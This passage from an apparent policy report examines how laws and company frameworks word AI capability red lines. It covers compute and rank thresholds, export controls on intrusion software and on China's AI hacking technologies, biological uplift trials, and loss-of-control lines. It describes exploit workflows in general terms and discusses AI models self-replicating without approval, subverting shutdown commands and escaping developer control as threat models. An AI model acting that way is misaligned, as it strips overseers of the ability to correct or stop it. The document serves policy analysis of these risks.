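A capability red line can use spending instead of compute to screen developers, but their models still need testing, because a $1 billion budget does not show which of a company's models can break into a protected network. A spending threshold also covers developers whose models are efficient enough to fall below a compute threshold, while a compute threshold can cover a company that rents a lot of computing power but does little other research. A drafter worried about missing models could cover developers that meet either threshold. Anthropic's framework covers only those that meet both, which exempts small companies but also exempts a well-funded developer if its training is efficient enough.

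### Rank and tested ability

A rule can also define the frontier relative to the best model available. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition does not need a new number every time the technology improves, but it does need a way to compare models.

Ho and colleagues supply one possible scale. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, using this formula:

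> score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and GPT-5 scored 2.65. A rule covering every model within a year's progress of GPT-5 would start at about 2.10. It would include o1-mini, at 2.16, and narrowly exclude GPT-4.5, at 2.09. But the yearly improvement could plausibly be between 0.45 and 0.67 units. The lower rate would exclude both models, and the higher rate would include both. A company with a model near the boundary would have good reason to dispute the estimate.

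A single scale also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark involving images. A model that is unremarkable overall could still be unusually good at finding software flaws. A model also keeps its dangerous abilities after it falls behind the leaders, so rank is better for deciding who must look for new dangers than for deciding when an old danger no longer matters.

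A trigger based on tested abilities tracks the danger most closely, but it takes effect late. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a law applies only once a company discovers a dangerous ability, the company has an incentive not to investigate. They also note that such abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to identify. They would not rule out a trigger based on clearly dangerous abilities, but would use it cautiously while experts disagree about what the evidence would look like.

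A separate screen removes some of this incentive. If every developer above a certain compute or spending level has to test, none can avoid testing by choosing not to look, though they can still test badly. Outside evaluators can help, but only if they can see the evidence and publish enough of it. METR examined Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks in 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. A regulator relying on such an assessment would need to see the unredacted version.

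### Who may change the figure, and how fast

The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This second power matters more in an emergency, because the Commission can use it without changing the rule for everyone.

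California's procedure is slower. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can change the definitions, and a bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. If efficiency improves sixfold in the intervening year, a given ability will then require a sixth of the computation it did when the department made its recommendation.

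Legislators could write the decay into the law by dividing the threshold by six every year. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 would become about 4.6 × 10^23. This would keep the level of ability that triggers the law roughly constant if the estimate were right, but it would cover many universities and small companies. A threshold that follows the frontier avoids this by letting the level of ability rise, so the law eventually stops covering models that legislators once considered dangerous enough to examine. No formula avoids both problems, which is a reason to give an agency some discretion.

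That discretion is controversial in the United States. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenues and AI spending. Even so, thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that an early critic called the bill awful because a regulator could move the thresholds and use them against open-weight models. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, described the rulemaking power as very strong in the FRONTIER Act and almost nonexistent in Anthropic's own draft bill. Bullock acknowledged that a weaker power might make sense for someone who feared that a president would abuse it to punish a company.

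The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's 2026 proposal specified how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than how thresholds would be defined or measured. Policymakers would have to settle the definitions and methods later, after states had lost the power to set their own. A compromise would let an agency lower a screening figure quickly, since this usually leads to more testing, but require a longer public process to raise the figure or change the red line.

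### When a rival has already crossed the line

Companies face pressure to loosen their red lines when a competitor releases a comparable model, and several frameworks provide for this. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

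Anthropic's earlier policy went further by allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. In that case, the company said, it would admit how high the overall risk had become and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

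The argument for these clauses is strongest when the competitor's model is already available to the people a red line is meant to stop. If anyone can download a model that plans cyberattacks, withholding an equally capable one prevents little additional harm and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The argument is much weaker if the competitor has only announced its model or released it only to approved users. A clause that covers expected releases lets two companies each loosen their rules because of what the other might do. Koessler and colleagues identified this danger in baselines that include future models.

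A company that holds back alone can also lose some of its lead over competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that keeping Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches. The post also describes a June pledge by Anthropic that would have applied only if every competitor slowed down too. In a November essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next training run, without that condition. However, Anthropic's October filing for investors had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Anthropic alone decides when the delay has served its purpose, and outsiders cannot verify the original start date or the new one.

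A law can make it harder for a company to use competitors as an excuse to relax its safeguards. It could count only competing models that the public can already obtain, require the regulator to test the company's model and the competitor's under the same conditions, and make the company publish its reasons before relaxing any safeguard. It could also require the company to restore its safeguards if the competitor withdraws its model, although this would help little once the competitor had published the weights.

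## Wording a line for hacking ability

Compute and spending thresholds determine which developers have to test their models. A capability red line also has to describe the ability they test for. Hacking is probably the hardest ability to describe, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program or its setup that lets someone do things the owner did not intend. People look for vulnerabilities by reading the code, or by giving the program unusual inputs and watching for errors. Many errors are harmless, so the next step is to write an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as opening a protected file. An intruder then has to use the exploit against a real target, avoid detection, reach other machines on the network, and steal or damage something.

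Defenders need to find flaws, and they usually need exploits too, because there are more flaws than they have time to fix. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), a summary of research by Google, monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed that year. If an exploit works on a hospital's own systems, the staff know the flaw is dangerous there, and they can rerun the exploit after the repair to check it.

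A model that only finds flaws can still help attackers. Help Net Security reports that an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups were within a week. Google's researchers also think attackers may be using language models to work out exploits from the patches and announcements that defenders publish.

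### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

Governments faced the same problem with ordinary software in December 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on "intrusion software". The Arrangement is a group of states, 41 at the time, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and control exports of them under their own laws. European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and the members wanted to restrict such sales.

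To count as intrusion software, a program had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective measures. It also had to extract or modify data, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that the program would run instructions from outside. The members controlled the technology for developing intrusion software, and the systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, such as the control centre that a spyware company sells to a police force. They did not control intrusion software itself, so a traveller with spyware on their phone did not need a licence to cross a border.

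The word "technology" caused much of the trouble that followed, because in export law it includes technical information. Anyone who explains exactly how to exploit a flaw is sharing information that helps someone develop intrusion software.

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the controls. It would have required a licence to export the listed items to any country except Canada. The department said the rule covered penetration-testing products, which break into a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and unpublished research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. It planned to refuse most applications for products that included or supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

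Under the proposed rule, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's router could have needed a licence to send that company a working exploit. Showing the exploit to a foreign colleague in the next office could have required one too, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. But the researcher could have published the exploit for everyone, including criminals, without a licence, because the controls excluded published information.

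The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss flaws across borders every day. The computer scientist Sergey Bratus and several co-authors had argued in 2014 that the definition described techniques rather than harm. Security products and some software updates also change how a running program behaves, so it is hard to exclude them from a definition based on the execution path.

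The department withdrew the proposal, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate the text. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology that people exchange as part of vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure here means finding a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The members also exempted software limited to delivering updates with the permission of the system's owner or administrator. They replaced the broad terms "operation" and "communication with" with "command and control", which better describes how a spyware operator directs infected devices.

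These amendments made the control depend on why someone sends an exploit and who receives it. The same file is exempt if a researcher sends it to a router company to fix the flaw, but may need a licence if a broker sells it to a foreign intelligence service. This test is harder to apply to an AI model, which may have millions of users with different purposes. The 2013 text probably does not cover most frontier models, because their developers did not specially design them to generate or control intrusion software. It might cover a hacking product that another company builds on such a model.

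### The hacking entries in China's draft

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft, Announcement 48, in which they try to word a line for AI specifically. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports that the government has kept since 2001. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm JT&N, counts six AI technologies that companies could not export and 17 that they could export only with a licence.

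The draft separates hacking abilities by function. It would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, adapt it to evade defences and automatically produce variants that avoid detection. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban would apply only if the technology meets certain thresholds and can attack critical information infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems. Exporting technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would require a licence rather than be banned, and only above certain benchmarks. JT&N attribute the lighter treatment to the technology's use in both defence and attack.

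The commerce ministry's reasons for the ban resemble those for red lines elsewhere. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote a ministry spokesperson who warned that malicious-code technology could endanger both national security and humanity's common security if non-state groups obtained it. The spokesperson said another aim was to keep AI under human control.

Small differences in wording could greatly change what the ban covers. A general-purpose model that writes malicious code well is probably "capable of" attacking a government network, because governments use much of the same software as everyone else. The draft's separate ban on exporting certain high-performance AI agents is narrower, covering those specially or mainly used in sensitive settings, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). If the malicious-code entry had the same condition, a developer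 could argue that even a very dangerous general-purpose model was outside the ban.

The thresholds in the two hacking entries matter just as much, but Akin's summary does not give them. It does give the thresholds for two other kinds of system. Systems that detect AI-generated media would need a licence if their accuracy and recall (the share of fakes they catch) were both at least 98%. For systems that address risks from transferring China's network data abroad, a more sensitive use, the threshold is lower, at 95%, and exports would be prohibited.

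A similar percentage for vulnerability discovery would depend heavily on the test. A tool that finds 90 of 100 known flaws in old, simple programs may find very few in a modern browser. ITmedia's *8635件の脆弱性をAIで診断→98％の確率でAIが悪用に成功した穴とは？* (2026), a report on a white paper by the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, mentions a model that succeeded in 98% of its attempts to exploit the Firefox 147 browser. The report cautions that this result reflects particular test conditions, not the model's success rate against ordinary company systems. A rule that sets a percentage therefore also has to specify the test. Exporters could then check their own products, which they could not do with a classified benchmark like the one the US government used in 2026.

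### The general triggers for large models

The draft would also require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model used at least 10^26 training operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, compared these conditions with Epoch AI's estimates for Chinese models in October 2026.

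| Trigger | Chinese models that met it | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | None; the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 | Use only a small part of the model for each piece of text |
| 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Build a model just below 2 trillion |
| Global top ten | No fixed list; any model that ranks highly on one of several measures | Stay out of rankings, or wait for newer models to push it down |

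Chinese developers have less computing power than their American competitors, and many use a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a fraction of its weights at a time. A common rule of thumb for training compute is:

> operations = 6 × weights in use × tokens of training text

As its name indicates, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights and uses 95 billion of them at a time. It would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) to reach 10^26 operations. A model that used all 2.4 trillion weights at once would reach that figure after about 7 trillion tokens.

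ChinaTalk therefore considers total parameters a much better proxy for the Chinese frontier than compute, although developers can choose the number. A company planning a 2.1-trillion-parameter model could probably cut it to 1.95 trillion with little loss of ability. Shrinking a model to stay under the line would be less attractive for Alibaba, which announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

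The top-ten trigger is the vaguest. A model can qualify on overall performance, specialised abilities, number of calls from users, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not name an official ranking. A weak model could qualify because it is cheap and therefore popular. The ranking applies at the time of export, so a developer could offer a model through an API for six months, wait for it to drop out of the top ten, and then send the weights abroad without this trigger applying.

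None of the three general triggers directly measures hacking ability. RANE's *china beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced ai models* (2026) reported in July that GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. By October, no Z.ai model had reached 2 trillion parameters and no Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations, so GLM 5.2 could meet only the trigger for a high ranking. Other entries, such as the one on vulnerability discovery, might still require a licence for it. The general triggers would also cover an enormous model that was poor at hacking.

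One reason for this mismatch is that the catalogue also protects Chinese industry. ChinaTalk classes the frontier-model controls as mainly protecting intellectual property and the hacking controls as mainly a security measure. The commerce ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. Removing them makes sense for trade secrets, but an old tool for attacking hospitals remains dangerous as long as hospitals have the flaws it exploits.

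The draft would also prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and require licences for those trained on "important data", which the country's cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times describes the 2-trillion-parameter trigger as applying to models trained on important data, but both law firms list the parameter trigger and important data as separate entries. According to JT&N, a developer doesn't need the important-data licence if the data is lawfully public. Important data is also exempt if it makes up no more than 0.1% of the training material (30 billion tokens in a set of 30 trillion) and the developer meets several other conditions, for example that the model does not reproduce the data.

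### What the draft leaves out

The draft's exemptions limit its effect on hacking more than its thresholds do. The controls would not cover AI technology already in the public domain through open release or an academic paper. According to Akin's summary, this exemption applies to every AI entry, including the prohibited ones. A company could not sell an unpublished malicious-code generator to a foreign buyer, but a generator that anyone could already download would be exempt. The American proposal of 2015 had much the same oddity. The exemption makes practical sense because an export ban cannot recall published weights, but it also gives developers a reason to publish before the rule takes effect.

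For restricted technologies, the ministry would grant automatic licences in several cases, including open-source release, joint research that uses foreign resources, and computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. The spokesperson described this as approval on filing. A developer could therefore probably publish the weights of a model whose hacking abilities fall in the restricted category after little more than a notification. The automatic licences would not cover prohibited technologies.

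Foreign customers could also use a restricted model through an API, website or app without an export licence, and so could people who run a lightweight version on their own devices. Installing the full model on servers abroad would count as an export, although it could qualify for an automatic licence if the developer owned the servers. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A criminal abroad who sends requests to a model in Shanghai receives its output, which may include a working exploit, but not the technology itself.

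This distinction is reasonable if the developer filters requests and closes the accounts of people who misuse the model, but the draft exempts API access regardless of the quality of those safeguards. The ministry's explanation mentions only restricted models, so it is unclear whether a foreign customer could use a prohibited malicious-code generator through an API. JT&N warn that a company could still need permission if it sent controlled technical files to a customer through an API.

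One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. It requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. Exports already under way on October 16 also need registration, and the ministry can extend the requirement to other situations. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk sees the registration requirement as a way for officials to gather data before they decide what to license.

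Comments closed on November 15, 2026. Akin still described the revisions as proposals in its November 20 summary, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version since. Several Chinese developers have already released models with weaker offensive abilities, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

### Four ways to draw the line

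Wassenaar, China and California have combined four methods of wording a line: by function, by the model's autonomy, by target and by intended user. Two invented cases show how these methods differ. In one, a hospital hires a security company to break into its patient-records system. The testers use an AI model to find a flaw, write an exploit, open a dummy record and report what they did. In the other, a criminal gang uses the same model to find and exploit the same flaw, then steals the real records and demands a ransom.

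| Line drawn by | Hospital's authorised test | Criminal intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Function: the model can write working exploits | Caught | Caught |
| Autonomy: the model can attack without human direction | Caught if the model works unattended | Missed if the gang directs each stage |
| Target: the model attacks critical infrastructure | Caught if the hospital counts as critical | Caught if the hospital counts as critical |
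| User: the owner has not given permission | Allowed | Caught if the supplier can identify the gang |

A line based on function is comparatively easy to test and can apply before release. But a rule against writing exploits applies equally to the hospital's testers and the gang. The drafter could allow exploits and prohibit the evasion of detection, as China's malicious-code entry partly does. This would permit the simple test above, but not a more demanding one that also checks whether the hospital's staff would notice an intruder.

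The two cases differ most clearly in function at the end, when the gang steals the records and demands money. These steps require much less technical skill than finding the flaw, so barring a model from them would hardly hinder the gang. A rule about malicious code can also miss intrusions that need none. ITmedia reports that GMO Flatt Security had recorded 8,635 vulnerabilities with its AI testing service by the end of September 2026, and that 71.8% involved flaws in a system's business rules or in its checks on identity and access. An intruder can sometimes exploit such a flaw with ordinary-looking requests that the system should have refused.

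California's SB 53 makes autonomy a criterion by counting only cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight. The main argument for this criterion is scale. If every intrusion takes a skilled person two weeks, a gang of five can attempt about 130 a year, but with a model that works alone, the gang can attempt as many as it can pay for. Autonomy also matters when no human intends an attack, as may happen if a model escapes its developer's control.

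Defenders want autonomous tools for the same reason. GMO Flatt Security's service carried out 593 AI assessments in three months, and a hospital that can afford one human-led test a year might run an automated test every week. A rule against autonomous attacks would stop the weekly tests but would not affect a gang whose members chose each step themselves. The gang could also use a fully autonomous model and have someone press "approve" every hour. A drafter who bases the line on autonomy has to specify what the human must understand and decide, because a required number of approvals is easy to meet.

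Target-based wording reflects the fact that an attack on a power station is worse than an attack on a bakery, but it cannot separate the two hospital cases, because the target is identical. It also describes a model's abilities poorly. If the hospital and the bakery use the same operating system, the ability to break into one is largely the ability to break into the other. A target-based line is more useful for specialised equipment, such as the controllers that open and close valves in a water plant. Testers can check whether a model can attack those controllers, and a developer that restricted this ability would affect fewer ordinary users. The plant's own security staff would still need an exemption.

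The legal difference between the hospital cases is whether the owner gave permission. The United States applied this distinction in October 2021, when it finally implemented the amended Wassenaar controls. The Commerce Department created an exception that lets companies export most controlled items to most countries without an individual licence. An exporter may not use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without authorisation from the system's owner, operator or administrator. The department also set stricter limits on sales to some foreign governments.

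Testing a model cannot show whether its user has permission, though. A supplier has to check identities, contracts and perhaps proof that the customer controls the system. A gang can still forge a contract or steal a tester's account, and a legitimate testing company may have a dishonest employee. Strict checks can also exclude legitimate researchers who have no client, such as someone who looks for flaws in free software on their own laptop, which requires nobody's permission. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot check who uses the model.

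A workable rule probably has to use function and autonomy to decide which models need restrictions, and permission to decide who may use them. An illustrative version could read:

> A model crosses the line if, with its safeguards switched off, it can take control of a protected test network without human direction. A developer may give access to such a model only to people who control the systems they intend to test or have written permission from those who do. Nobody needs a licence to report a flaw, or an exploit that proves it, to the people responsible for fixing it.

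Under this rule, the hospital's testers could use the model after showing their contract, and the gang would have to deceive the developer to get access. The independent researcher would qualify by testing software on a personal laptop, and the rule's last sentence keeps the 2017 exemption for disclosure. But a model that fell just short of taking over the network by itself would face no restriction, even if it could do nine-tenths of the work for a skilled gang. The drafter could add a lower threshold for models that write reliable exploits with human help, and require their developers to monitor for misuse without limiting who may use the models.

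## Wording lines for biological weapons and for loss of control

A model can break into a practice network by itself, but making a biological weapon still requires a person who can obtain materials and do laboratory work. Lines for biological and chemical weapons therefore usually depend on uplift, the extra help a person gets from the model. Lines for loss of control depend on what a model could do against the wishes of the people running it.

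### What an uplift line has to specify

Proposed laws have begun to use the word "uplift". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban AI systems with certain "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons as one of these characteristics. On a broad reading, a model that explains a chemistry textbook well would qualify. To narrow the test, a drafter has to specify whose work the model must improve, what other means it is compared with, and how much of the job the improvement must cover.

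The choice of user can reverse the result. In this invented example, the same model helps novices and experts with a difficult project:

| User | Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novice | 0.1% | 1% | 10 times | 0.9 points |
| Expert | 20% | 30% | 1.5 times | 10 points |

A rule that applies when a model makes success five times as likely would cover this model because of its effect on novices, while a rule that applies at an increase of five percentage points would cover it because of its effect on experts. The number of people who try also matters. If 1,000 novices and 10 experts tried, the model would add nine successes among the novices and one among the experts, though that expert might do far more damage.

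A new model could be compared with a library, a search engine or last year's models. OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline stops a developer from arguing that each model adds only a little to the one before. However, it is increasingly hard to reproduce in a trial because ordinary search engines now supply AI-written answers.

The share of the work a model helps with matters because a project fails if any essential stage fails. Suppose a project has four stages and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, which gives about a 6% chance of completing them all. A model that makes one stage certain raises the overall chance to 12.5%, while a model that raises every stage to 80% brings it to 41%. A test of one stage could rank these models in the wrong order.

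### How three companies word the biological line

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use uplift, but they assume different users.

| Company | Line for less skilled users | Line for experts or new threats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Significant help for capable groups, such as expert-backed teams, with weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes |
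| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help that lets someone with basic relevant training create a known threat | Help that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that completes the whole process through laboratory equipment without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help for groups with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level |

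Anthropic revised its second line, the threshold for novel weapons, in May 2026 to make it "better track the threat model of concern", and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

Changing the assumed user from novice to expert raises the line and also changes what testers have to look for. A novice may benefit greatly from a patient explanation of a published procedure that an expert already knows, while an expert may benefit from an original idea that a novice could not carry out. A specialised biological design tool could therefore cross the expert line while being useless to a novice, and a developer that tested it only with novices would miss this.

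These red lines are less precise about amounts than about types of user. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's novice line could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 10,000 people tried, that could mean one success or 10,000. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness across the industry in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The grades cover only the written frameworks, and the companies' actual practices may be better or worse.

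Some vagueness is deliberate, because a precise public threshold for weapons work could show an attacker which abilities matter most. A regulator could therefore publish the user, the comparison and the required increase, but keep the test tasks confidential.

### What controlled studies have found

The best evidence on novices comes from two randomised or controlled comparisons published in 2026, which support different conclusions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of virology-related tasks either with access to language models or relying on the internet.

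About four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could plausibly have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

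*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) found a much larger effect on work at a computer. It compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts with internet access on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the participants had not learned to get the most from them.

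An earlier trial, run by Anthropic in 2025, also measured written work. Small groups had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who could also use Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's novice threshold, and released it with stricter safeguards.

These results probably differ because a written answer does not give someone practical laboratory skill or show them why an experiment has failed. A line that required proof of uplift in a laboratory would not have applied to the models Hong and colleagues tested, but a line based on planning or problem-solving probably would have. Drafters therefore have to decide which kind of evidence counts before the results are known.

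The laboratory trial provides little reassurance about models released in late 2026. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect, and the models it tested were more than a year old by then. Neither of the 2026 studies measured how much a model helps an expert, so the lines in the table's second column remain almost untested.

### Legitimate scientists and dangerous work

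Uplift studies can show whether a model helps someone, but not whether that person intends harm. In September 2026 Anthropic described stopping scientists from doing potentially dangerous biological work with Claude. Such cases are harder to judge than the hospital break-in, where the testers could show a contract from the network's owner. A question about what makes a virus spread may come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone who wants to cause an outbreak, and the same answer may help both.

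Checking identity solves only part of the problem. A legitimate university scientist can still do an experiment that would be disastrous if a pathogen escaped, so a developer may have reason to block work by people it does not suspect. It may also block valuable research because it cannot see the laboratory's precautions or the university safety committee's approval. A red line for biology could allow vetted researchers to use a restricted model, but it would also have to address what work they may use it for.

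### Self-replication and shutdown

Misuse lines are based on what a person could do with a model's help. For loss of control, an ability is dangerous only if the model also uses it without being asked or against instructions.

Self-replication, for instance, means copying the model's weights to another computer and running them there. Developers' own software does this whenever they add servers. The 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety therefore objected to copying without explicit human approval. Testers can build a practice network, instruct a model to copy itself to a new machine and see whether it succeeds. They would need other tests to find out whether a model with this ability ever copies itself uninstructed.

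Evading shutdown is even harder to define as an ability. An AI agent that manages servers has to stop, restart and protect programs, and one of those programs may be the agent itself. Sanders and Casar's bill, as summarised in their *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would have a new federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities "like subverting shutdown commands". A developer could hardly remove the underlying skill without making the agent useless for managing servers. It would be more practical to limit the agent's permissions and draw the line at behaviour, such as any attempt to block an authorised shutdown during a fixed set of trials.

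In 2025, OpenAI chose not to set thresholds for self-replication and preventing shutdown. It put them among its new "research" categories instead, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The Decoder explained that these categories are for risks that OpenAI understands poorly or cannot yet evaluate well, whereas its "tracked" categories have established safety protocols. The distinction avoids arbitrary thresholds, but it leaves some of the most serious dangers without a firm trigger because nobody knows how to test for them. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were underdeveloped throughout the industry, and that most companies described research plans instead of protections.

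### Automated AI research

A model that can do AI research could speed up every other danger, and companies have tried to write thresholds for this capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, but most company thresholds apply before a system reaches that point.

Anthropic's 2025 policy drew a line at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Its February 2026 policy instead refers to automating, or dramatically accelerating, the work of large, top-tier research teams. OpenAI's "High" level is equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its "Critical" level includes producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Google DeepMind refers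 both to automating its research teams and to substantially accelerating AI progress.

OpenAI's Critical level is unusually easy to measure, but a company might confirm that it has reached that level only after months of rapid progress. METR found a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, well short of the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's threshold, though the baselines differ. A drafter might still want some duties to apply at the twofold pace.

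The consequences are also less definite than for weapons. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic promises to keep specified access controls, security measures and filters on any model that reaches its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do. For a model that reaches the automated research threshold, it promises to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap.

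### What AI researchers thought of such lines

Field and colleagues' interviews with 25 people covered this kind of red line. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but even those who supported red lines saw problems with putting them into practice.

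Concrete lines tend to measure something other than the danger itself. In an intelligence explosion, for example, AI systems build better AI systems, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. A limit on the share of a company's code that AI writes would be more concrete than this idea, but a poor measure of it. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), yet people there still direct the research. A limit of 50% would have applied too early, and a limit of 100% might never apply if engineers kept writing a few lines.

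One participant noted that even optimising a compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can run, could count as self-improvement. A researcher at a frontier company expected a fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might automate some research without much happening. A former frontier-company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Their crudeness is a weakness, but it also makes them harder for a company to reinterpret under pressure.

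Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency. Transparency matters especially here because 17 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. A red line that applied only at public release would not cover such a model while it was helping to build the next one.

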